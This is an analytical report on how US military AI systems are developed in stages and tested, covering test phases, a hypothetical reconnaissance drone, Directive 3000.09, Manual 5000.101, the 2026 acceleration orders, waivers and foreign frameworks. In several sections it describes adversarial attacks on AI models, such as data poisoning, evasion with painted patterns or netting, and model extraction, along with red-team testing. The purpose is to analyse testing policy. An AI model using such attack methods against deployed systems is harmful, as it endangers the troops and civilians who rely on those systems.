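# Staged development and adversarial testing of military AI systems

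## How military AI systems are built, tested and fielded

An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or decision aid in which at least one function depends on an AI model. Models built with machine learning are the hardest to test. To build one that recognises trucks, developers give an algorithm many pictures labelled with the right answer, instead of writing rules. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal values until its outputs match the labels.

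Armed forces test military AI systems before using them, much as they test aircraft and missiles, and the order of the steps predates AI. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, so this section describes the steps and offices of the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Other countries may divide the work differently.

### From requirement to update

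A programme begins when a military service states what it needs a system to do. A programme manager turns this requirement into a contract, and a company does most of the building. A senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides at fixed points whether the programme may continue. Mistakes made early in a programme can be hard to see. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose maker earns a reward for catching every attack. Training then penalises every miss, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it.

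The developer's data scientists next collect raw material such as video or radar returns, correct and label it, and divide it up. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, the data end up in four sets. Developers use training data to train the model and validation data to tune it. They share a test set with testers for measuring the finished model. Government testers also keep an independent test set, which the developer never sees and which includes examples unlike those in training. The other data are harder for outsiders to check. The people who prepare the data may be the only ones who check them, and standard contract language on "data" may not cover training data, so the Department of Defense urges programmes to settle access to the data in the contract.

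During integration, engineers build the model into the drone, ship or command post. They typically start in pure simulation, connect real hardware to the simulation, and then move to a prototype and to hardware close to the production version. Tests become more realistic but slower at each step. If a fault is in the model, the team has to go back to the model's data or training while others on the programme want to move ahead.

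In developmental testing, the developer or the programme office tests the system during design to find and fix faults and to check it against the contract. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it works for its mission. A service's operational test agency runs these tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees them independently of the programmes and gives its assessments to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The National Academies, the country's scientific advisory bodies, studied the US Air Force's testing in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The study describes the traditional loop, in which a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers and one that fails operational testing goes back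 to developmental testing.

Several people can hold up a system, but most testers can only report their findings. A safety evaluator must issue a release before ordinary service members may operate the system in a test. The operational test office reviews the test plans of programmes on its oversight list. Weapons that select and engage targets without further human action need extra reviews by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The milestone decision authority decides whether to produce the system, weighing test results alongside factors such as software maturity and remaining risks.

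Development and testing continue after release. A service declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and may not declare full capability until years later. Meanwhile, the terrain, the equipment and the enemy's habits may come to differ from those in the training data, and performance can fall, which testers call drift. The programme manager must specify in advance what will trigger new operational testing, and the Department of Defense expects test organisations to support ways of returning a misbehaving system to an earlier version or a safer mode. For systems with lethal or safety-critical roles, the National Academies committee backed the operational test office's proposal that every substantive update should pass a short operational test, in simulation if necessary, before it is fielded. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend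 on how much an update changes, and later updates to need less testing than early ones.

### Increments, updates, limited releases, spirals and concurrency

The waterfall is the older way of building software. MITRE's *Software Engineering/Development Approaches* defines it as a process in which a team settles the requirements, designs and builds the whole system, tests it, and delivers it at one point in time. People often call five different departures from this process "iterative" or "agile" development, but evidence about one of them is of little use in judging the others.

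An increment is a defined set of functions that a team develops, tests and releases before it adds the next set. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes each increment as keeping everything the system could already do and adding something new. In this description, planners know roughly what the final system will be and postpone part of the work. It also assumes that the parts connect through fixed interfaces, so adding a new part never requires reworking the old ones.

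Spiral development leaves the final requirement open. The software engineer Barry Boehm published the model in 1985. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon made evolutionary acquisition (delivery in successive instalments) its preferred approach in 2000, after years of advice to give up the waterfall model. Officials then had trouble distinguishing evolutionary acquisition from spiral development. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported a memorandum in which the acquisition chief, Pete Aldridge, conceded "there has been some confusion" about what spiral development meant. The distinction matters to testers because they can outline tests for the finished system at the outset if its increments are planned, but not if its final requirement is still unknown, as in spiral development.

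Updating a model already in service can change its behaviour without adding any function. If a team retrains a vehicle classifier on pictures of snow, for example, the system still does the same job, but its behaviour on snow changes, and its behaviour on sand may change too. The proper check is regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to find out whether something that worked has stopped working.

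The Department of Defense recommends phased fielding, in which a system goes to a few units before its wider release, as a way to reduce risk. This exposes fewer people to a fault at first but does not change the system itself. It can limit harm and produce early reports from users only if someone collects the reports and has the authority to halt the wider release.

Concurrency means producing or fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested. The American sequence allows some concurrency, since the first small production batch can begin based on developmental test results and an early operational assessment, and only the decision on full-rate production must wait for the operational test. An incremental programme can avoid concurrency by finishing tests on each increment before building the next. A programme can also be concurrent without increments if it starts producing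 a complete design that is only partly tested, and a costly failure of that kind is not an argument against increments.

### Adversarial testing and its neighbours

In adversarial testing, testers search for inputs, conditions or tactics that make the system fail. The group that plays the opponent is called the red team.

Adversarial testing resembles testing in harsh conditions, but the tester uses each result to choose the next attempt. A team that flies a drone in rain, dust and darkness has usually chosen those conditions in advance, and they do not get harder in response to the drone's performance. According to the Department of Defense, conventional statistical designs can describe a model's average performance, but finding its worst performance requires step-by-step red-teaming of conditions between the planned test points. Software can automate part of this search if officials have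 accepted a simulation as realistic enough.

Cyber penetration testers try to break into a system's software or networks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) places cybersecurity tests inside operational testing, with representative users and potentially with the network defenders and help desk. Penetration testing overlaps with adversarial testing because an intruder who reaches the training data can corrupt them, an attack known as data poisoning. But an enemy can also fool a classifier without any access to the system, for example by hanging a patterned sheet over a truck, so a drone that passes every penetration test could still fail to recognize the truck.

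Staff officers also use "red-teaming" to mean having a group argue the enemy's side against a plan or strategy. This tests human reasoning and may not involve any AI-enabled system, so a ministry that reports many such exercises has not shown that it tests its own AI models by attacking them.

### A drone in four increments

Suppose an army buys a small reconnaissance drone and adds its functions one at a time.

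| Increment | Ordinary tests | Adversarial tests | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: mark that an object is in view | Misses and false alarms by terrain, light, weather and altitude | Netting, decoys, concealment in clutter | None |
| Classify: name the object, such as tank, truck or ambulance | Confusion between classes; objects absent from training | Painted patterns, disguised vehicles | Detection |
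| Track: follow the same object over time | Lost tracks and swapped identities when vehicles cross or pass behind buildings | Bunching, smoke, a switch of vehicles under a bridge | Detection, classification |
| Propose as target: put the object before an operator for decision | Whether operators catch wrong proposals, under time pressure and when tired | Floods of decoys; civilian vehicles made to resemble military ones | The whole chain |

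Early test flights might use a cheaper, simpler aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends such stand-ins because they let a team find problems sooner and at less cost, but cautions that they may hide interactions that appear only in the complete aircraft.

Each function uses the output of the one before it, so an error in one can pass to the next, which is called propagation. If the detector misses a vehicle, the classifier never receives it. If the classifier labels an ambulance as an armoured car, the tracker will follow it as one, and the operator will see a steady box with a high-confidence label. An error compounds when its effect, or the work needed to repair it, grows as the team builds later functions, data, training and habits on top of it. If nobody tested the detector over snow, for example, snow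 is a test gap, meaning a condition the system will meet in use but did not meet in testing. If engineers then use the detector's output to prepare training data for the tracker, and operators learn to rely on the result, the team has to fix the detector, correct the data, retrain the tracker, repeat the tests and retrain the operators.

The tests in the last column of the table are needed because the interfaces that are fixed in the textbook increment may not stay fixed. To save computing power, the developer might build the tracker on the same underlying network as the detector, and retraining that network for one would then alter the other. The Department of Defense warns that even separate modules can have "hidden coupling", dependencies between components that a modular design obscures. These dependencies can let a failure cascade in ways engineers find hard to diagnose.

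A designer could add a monitor that switches to a simpler, more dependable method whenever the picture looks unlike the training data. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It can make the drone safer, but testers must also establish that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works, and that the simpler method can do the job.

### Why one test of a fixed configuration falls short

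Aircraft testers traditionally fix the design, fly it at chosen speeds and altitudes, and infer what happens in between. The inference is sound because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. They have no such guide for learned models, in which a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The inputs where this happens may be scattered through the range of normal use instead of lying at its edges. Standard statistical test designs assume smoothness between test points, so the Department of Defense judges that they tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are.

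The system's configuration also changes, because developers retrain models as conditions change and some systems may keep learning in use. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Officials therefore want conclusions that hold beyond the version tested, which requires evidence other than test scores. One way to organise this evidence is an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two.

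Constant revision also blurs the line between developmental and operational testing. The National Academies committee concluded that a process with a clear boundary between them, which had served most Air Force weapons for 70 years, fails when applied to AI. That is the judgement of experts who heard from the test organisations, and it does not apply equally to all systems. Software that follows rules written by people poses no new problem for testers, even when its makers call it AI, and mathematical proof can bound the worst error of some learned models. Repeated testing also means that programmes must keep and fund test teams and equipment that they would once have disbanded after fielding.

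### Three claims and the evidence that can bear on them

Advocates of staged development claim that it makes military AI more dependable, because a team that adds one function at a time has fewer places to look when something breaks and hears from users sooner. However, repeated changes to a learned model may invalidate earlier test results. Official rules can show what armed forces require, but not whether the requirement works. Calculations can show under what assumptions staging helps, and laboratory experiments on updates can test one of those assumptions, that old functions survive new training. Audits and programme records provide the most direct evidence of whether staging makes systems more dependable, but managers do not choose their methods at random, and staging will look better than it is if they choose it for easier projects.

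Another claim is that adversarial testing deserves high and early priority. Its importance and its timing are separate questions, since a test may be well worth doing and still be wasted on a prototype that will change completely next month. Laboratory attacks can prove that a weakness exists. Red-team exercises and field trials can show whether people find it in a working system, what resources that takes, and whether ordinary tests would have found it anyway. Wartime use shows which weaknesses opponents exploit. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, give the usual reason for bringing testers in early, which is to reduce the number of problems that surface late in development. Judging whether that reason holds for adversarial testing requires records of when faults were found and what they cost to repair, as well as an account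 of what else the testers could have done with the same days on the range.

The remaining claim, that gaps in early testing cause errors to compound, is the hardest to establish. The evidence must connect the untested condition, through the functions and habits that developed around it, to a larger failure or a more expensive repair, so a bad result after limited testing is not enough. Accident investigations sometimes trace these connections in detail, but they start from disasters and so cannot show how often a gap did no harm. Calculations and experiments on linked functions can supply the missing cases, including those in which an error shrinks as it passes through the system. For example, a tracker that discards any object visible for only one frame will remove many of the detector's false alarms before an operator sees them.

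## What official rules say about stages and adversarial tests

Official rules record what an armed force intends to do, but they are weak evidence of what it does, because outsiders can rarely compare the two. In September 2023, for example, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on how it applied its review of autonomous weapons to any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It still matters whether the rules require staged development and adversarial testing or only recommend them, because a programme that is short of time may do only what is required.

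Four American documents matter most. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, governs the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including many that are not weapons. The other two call for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026) on 9 January, and President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June.

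| Document | What it covers | Staged development | Adversarial testing | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No rule on increments; some weapons need senior approval before formal development and before fielding | Tests "against adaptive adversaries"; no method or date | Changes after the initial operational test |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational testing of AI-enabled systems, except generative AI and some other types | No rule on increments; testing must keep pace with the model | Data poisoning, evasion and other named attacks | Criteria that the programme manager sets in advance |
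| AI strategy memorandum | AI across the whole department | Field early, collect feedback within days, update | No required test | None stated |
| NSPM-11 | AI across the national security agencies | None stated | Joint exercises with willing companies, as an option | None stated, but companies may not materially modify a system without government approval |

All four bind the officials they address, and none of them requires a programme to build its system in increments.

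### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 applies to armed platforms and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. As long as it carried no weapon, the reconnaissance drone described earlier would probably stay outside the directive through all four increments, even when it proposes targets. Officials might decide otherwise if they treated the drone and the gun that fires on its proposals as a single weapon system.

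The directive distinguishes two classes of covered weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may find, track, identify and rank possible targets by itself.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defences that fire only at equipment, such as a system that protects a base against a sudden missile attack, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Whether a weapon needs these approvals therefore depends on how officials classify it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous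 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

Officials check different things at each of the two approvals. Formal development begins at the decision that starts the main engineering phase of a large programme, or after the preliminary design review of a smaller one. At that point officials verify that the programme has a plan to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions", but they do not have to see any results. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under such conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use. A programme can therefore pass the first approval and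 settle its design before anyone has tested a prototype against adversary actions.

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. A unit can therefore try out a prototype in an exercise, and learn from it, before the second approval. Using a prototype in combat still counts as fielding, because the definition includes operational use of weapons that come from prototyping efforts.

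Staged development can also postpone the senior review. Suppose the army arms its drone and releases the same four increments in order, with an operator choosing every target. The weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. If a fifth increment lets it choose and attack targets alone, the drone counts as a modification of an existing non-autonomous weapon, and both approvals apply. By then the detector may have been in service for years, and the reviewers would judge a decision function that depends on several older functions. They could use the service record as evidence, which is an advantage of adding functions in stages, but requiring a different detector would be expensive.

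### What the directive requires of testers

The directive's testing duties are broader than its approval duties. Section 3 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however a service buys them and whether or not the Pentagon's test offices oversee them. Testing must help ensure that the weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A tester who took the word "adaptive" seriously would need an opponent who could change tactics between runs, because decoys chosen before the trial do not adapt to what the weapon does.

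The directive does not mention a red team in its testing section, set a number of test days or specify the stage of development at which attacks must start. It does require repeated cybersecurity tests and tests of whether the AI is "robust according to design requirements". Under that wording, testers judge robustness against the requirements the programme wrote at the beginning. If the requirements for a vehicle classifier never mentioned painted patterns or netting, the classifier might meet them and still be easy to fool, although the general duty to test against adaptive opponents would still apply.

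Under the directive, changes made to a weapon after its initial operational test must go through appropriate tests, as the operational test office directs, to show that they have not degraded "critical safety features". The directive describes these changes in terms of the system's operating states, such as searching, tracking or engaging. A new or revised state requires additional tests suited to it. A change to the table that sets out how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

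This scheme fits software with written rules better than it fits a learned model. When engineers retrain the classifier on an armed drone, they change which vehicles cause the drone to move from searching to tracking, but its states and the permitted moves between them may stay the same. The broader words "any further changes" still cover the retraining, but the part of the directive that would call for a full operational test might not. The duty also begins only after the initial operational test, so this clause does not require anyone to repeat earlier tests between increments that are still in development.

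The other trigger leads to a new senior review. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs fresh approval before development and before fielding if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". A programme could make a dozen small updates, none substantial on its own, and end up with a weapon quite unlike the approved one. The directive partly guards against this because the comparison is with what officials approved, not with the latest version. But someone has to keep making that comparison, which requires knowing how the latest model behaves.

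If an enemy introduces a new countermeasure but the weapon stays the same, the directive does not require a senior review. It does require the service that owns the weapon to monitor the operating environment for changes that call for more tests.

### Named attacks in Manual 5000.101

The directive does not specify how to conduct adversarial testing, but Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 does so in part, in its rules on live fire testing. Live fire testing traditionally means firing real munitions at a vehicle or ship to see how well it survives, or firing a weapon to see how much damage it does. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, these tests must now include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

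Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Interrogation means querying a system to learn about it. Evasion means deceiving it into a wrong result, as with the patterned sheet over a truck. Extraction is less clear. Security researchers usually use the term for an attacker recovering a model, or its training data, by studying its outputs. The manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI more than an attack. Two test teams could therefore reasonably disagree about what testing for extraction requires.

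The list also does not specify how much effort testing should involve. The manual requires the programme manager to give test organisations access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, but it does not set how much of that knowledge the attackers should use, how long they should work, or what success rate should cause concern. A programme could report that it had tested for evasion after running freely available attack software for an afternoon, or after giving specialists months with the model and a field full of decoys.

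Under the manual, testers must evaluate the model once it is part of the complete system, including the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities. Testing the model alone and tracking its performance under attack during training are among the things that testing "may include". The manual therefore leaves some of the earliest adversarial work optional, although a weakness is usually easier to fix before other functions depend on the model. However, operational testing must keep pace with the model's development, and test methods for the model are to cover its robustness to adversarial inputs.

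The department's advice on developmental testing is more favourable to early attacks and to stages, and it includes the recommendations described earlier, such as using cheap stand-in aircraft for early flights. But the two developmental testing guidebooks of 2025 are guidance, so a programme manager can ignore them without breaking any rule. Early in development, a programme therefore has a general obligation to test realistically and a good deal of advice about how to do it, but it does not face a binding list of attacks until late in development.

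The manual covers updates more thoroughly than increments. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train each model, including whether they train it during a test event, and must identify the regression tests that follow. The test strategy must list which measurements testers will repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model or convert it to run on different hardware. A model compressed to fit a drone's small processor may behave differently from the version that passed its tests on a larger computer, even though the change adds no function and uses no new training data.

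The programme manager sets the criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. The manager knows the system best and also answers for its schedule and cost. If the criterion is a fall in accuracy, for instance, the manager chooses how large the fall must be. For programmes on its oversight list, the operational test office must approve any exception to the manual.

These rules do not cover a large class of systems. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The department promised to extend the manual to these methods when test procedures for them mature. Just over a year later, the department's leadership made generative models the centre of its AI strategy.

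### The speed orders of 2026

The January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War describes military AI as a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its most concrete provision requires the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the newest commercial AI models can be in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this schedule becomes a primary criterion in buying models. The provision does not oblige every unit to switch to every new model, so a commander or programme could still take longer.

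A month leaves little time for the testing that Manual 5000.101 describes, which involves independent data, realistic users and several kinds of attack. The manual also does not cover generative AI, so it would not apply to most of the newest commercial models. The 30-day target therefore covers the type of AI for which the department had the least developed rules on operational testing.

The memorandum also orders the department to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", and several other activities. The wording could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of data. But the sentence also mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing requirements are among the policies that slow fielding. A programme manager could therefore cite the order to support either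 a request for more time on a test range or a decision to skip a test.

To deal with such obstacles, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Under Directive 3000.09, the same under secretary oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and is one of the three officials who approve them before formal development. An official who knows the tests well may be able to tell which are useful and which are redundant. The arrangement also makes one office responsible for both the quality of early testing and the removal of requirements that delay fielding.

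Seven projects are to set the pace:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try out ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.
- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations, so that forces can stay ahead of opponents who also use AI.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
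- Project Grant uses AI to make deterrence respond to events instead of relying on fixed postures.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel.
- Enterprise Agents develops a method for building AI agents for office work.

Each project had six months to reach a first demonstration by its intended users, and its leader reports progress every month. The required measures are speed of deployment and length of the operating cycle. For AI systems more generally, future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The memorandum does not mention failure rates or results under attack. The Chief Digital and AI Office could include them in its measure of mission impact, but is not required to.

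Swarm Forge and Ender's Foundry come closest to adversarial testing, since both involve a thinking opponent. Their stated purpose is to discover new ways of fighting and to stay ahead of enemies. A team can do both without searching a particular model for weaknesses or repeating the search after an update.

The memorandum does favour one kind of staged work, mostly what this report earlier defined as updating in service. It calls for giving systems to operators, gathering feedback within days and "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". It does not require old tests to be repeated after an update. The order does require modular designs, so that a military service can replace one component without the original contractor. Such designs make the replacement easier to install, but they do not prevent the hidden dependencies between components that the department's own testing advice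 warns about.

Agent Network is an example of a system that might fall into a gap between the testing rules. AI agents are programs, often built on generative models, that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The project covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders, apparently the same project. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. Bloomberg also found that targeting doctrine revised in April anticipates future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

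If officials class such an agent as a decision aid rather than part of a weapon, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. If the agent runs on a generative model, Manual 5000.101 does not apply either. General rules on testing and cybersecurity would still apply, but the duty to test against adaptive adversaries and the list of AI attacks would not automatically apply. Classing the agent as a decision aid is open to argument, because the directive counts cueing and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer at a headquarters who receives a ranked list of targets from an agent may be unable to tell which rules governed the agent's testing.

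### Assurance returns in June

In NSPM-11, issued five months after the January strategy memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also required them to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to put in place "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read this combination as a departure from the administration's earlier orders, which had concentrated on removing restrictions. But the January memorandum remained in place, and NSPM-11 does not specify whether speed or testing takes priority when the two conflict.

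The memorandum defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The ethical principles for AI in Directive 3000.09 refer only to testing within a system's defined uses. Taken literally, the newer definition would require testers to fly a drone trained for deserts over snow as well, even if no one planned to use it there. That would expose gaps in testing that the older wording allows a programme to ignore. The memorandum does not specify how far outside the intended conditions testers should go, and no model can perform well everywhere.

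Several provisions could make adversarial testing easier. Agencies were to include a national security test range for AI in a plan for computing resources, if money is available. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods for review. Partnerships with AI companies "may include" joint red-team exercises, but the partnerships are meant to protect advanced American models from theft and similar threats. Such an exercise could show that a foreign service can copy a model without testing whether camouflage can fool it.

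NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision is probably meant to control suppliers, but it would also help testers. A vendor can invalidate earlier test results by improving a model, and the unit using it may not notice. If testers knew about the change, they could at least repeat the most important tests, although the memorandum does not make approval conditional on retesting.

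Later orders in 2026 went further towards conditional and reusable approvals, most clearly for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, reproduced the Pentagon's announcement of a memorandum under which officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data. They may grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, so some details may have changed.

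An interim approval can work as a stage in which a base gets the weapon for six months under limits, and the results decide what follows. The rule on repeating reviews is more troublesome for retrained models. Services are not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". An engineer may be able to judge the risk of a new explosive charge from its design, but finding out whether retraining a model has created a new risk usually requires a test. If officials demand proof of a new risk before they allow the test, they may never get that proof.

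Two other orders of September 2026 differ somewhat in approach. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a memorandum of 30 September that assigns a central office for autonomous systems to try out a new way of buying them that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September sets stricter rules for programmers who use AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, code written by AI must pass the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, and a human must approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. The instruction covers the tools used to build software, not the behaviour of a learned model in a weapon, but these records would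 help an investigator find out when a fault was introduced.

### What officials can waive

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so tests required by statute are more secure than tests required only by department rules. Most AI-specific tests are required only by department rules.

Manual 5000.101 cites as its authority several sections of Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. The board cannot set these laws aside. Section 139 establishes the head of the operational test office. Section 4171 requires a major weapon programme to finish its initial operational test before full-rate production. Section 4172 requires realistic survivability and lethality testing of major systems before full-rate production, though the Secretary of Defense can waive it in certain cases by certifying to Congress that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

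The official rules offer less protection than they may seem to. The production rules apply to large programmes, so they may not cover a subscription to a commercial AI model or a small purchase of cheap drones. They also do not specify attacks on AI. Congress requires survivability testing, but the department itself chose to count data poisoning and evasion as part of it, and could remove them from the manual without a change in the law.

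| Duty | Where it comes from | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
| Testing weapons against adaptive adversaries | Directive 3000.09 | No waiver in the directive; possibly the board |
| Tests for data poisoning, evasion and other AI attacks | Manual 5000.101 | The operational test office, for programmes it oversees; possibly the board |
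| Operational test of a major weapon before full-rate production | Statute | Not the board |
| Survivability and lethality tests of a major system before full production | Statute | The Secretary of Defense, with certification to Congress |

Under Directive 3000.09, any one of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior reviews in a case of urgent military need. The waiver covers only those reviews. Section 3 still applies, so a weapon fielded without senior approval must still go through realistic testing, and testers must still check later changes.

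Section 3 is department policy and not law, so the Barrier Removal Board's authority, read literally, extends to it. A lawyer might object that Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure, which a general order does not replace. But the Secretary outranks the deputy who approved the directive, and his order came later. The January memorandum does not mention the directive, and the two texts do not resolve the conflict.

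Congress has tried to require that it be told about waivers. A provision written for the defence authorization act for 2026 adds section 130g to Title 10. In the version held by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver "under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" or a successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver is likely to last.

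This provision requires notice to Congress but not its consent, and members could learn of a waiver as late as a month after it took effect. The wording may also leave a gap. If the board waived the directive's testing duties using authority from the January memorandum, the department could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive. On that reading, the provision would not entitle Congress to notice, even though the waiver would remove more testing than one made under the directive. The provision also would not cover a waiver of the attack tests in Manual 5000.101 unless that waiver involved the directive too.

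### The ordered revision of the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, which matches the early September date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan's article in late July still treated the update as pending. No published text since then shows whether the department met the deadline or what it changed, so the 2023 edition is the latest that outsiders can examine. Anyone applying its provisions to a current programme would need to check for a newer one.

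A week after Trump signed the order to revise the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would limit the harm if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. His letter is not evidence that the revision makes any of these changes. Under NSPM-11, the department must keep the directive consistent with the memorandum's requirements for reliability and testing as well as its push for adoption.

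Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. The operational test office, whose budget the administration was seeking to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

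If Congress passed these provisions, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer claim authority over the duties they contain. The repository might be even more useful for studying testing, because it would record near misses that never become accident investigations. The House committee's version is weaker because it would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave the details to the department. Congress had not passed a final act by 17 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

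### Rules outside the United States

Other governments' public documents tend to share the broad principles of the American ones, but fewer of them include the detail a tester would need.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It calls for appropriate and rigorous testing of military AI within its defined uses and throughout its life. It also asks states to make sure, through measures such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning or are continuously updated. The wording closely resembles that of Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires tests after a change, while a state could follow this provision of the declaration through monitoring alone. The declaration does not require states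 to develop systems in increments or test them with red teams.

In 2021, the NATO allies adopted principles of responsible use that likewise commit them to testing and assurance throughout a system's life. The principles leave the choice of tests to NATO and national certification procedures, so allies with either strict or lax procedures can endorse them.

Britain has gone further by giving its defence organisations a mandatory directive, Joint Service Publication 936 on dependable AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers the development and use of AI across defence, including decision aids and office systems that would fall outside Directive 3000.09. India's armed forces received a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) in October 2024. It groups its criteria under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness,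 and privacy. These give evaluators a common vocabulary. Adversarial testing would fit under the first two, but the headings alone do not establish how hard evaluators must try to make a system fail, or at what stage.

There is less public evidence about China. In 2021 its government issued a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, but this is a diplomatic statement and contains no test procedure. It does not show how early the People's Liberation Army runs adversarial tests on its own models, or whether it repeats tests after an update. The lack of a detailed public manual does not prove that Chinese testing is poor, since armed forces often keep such documents secret.

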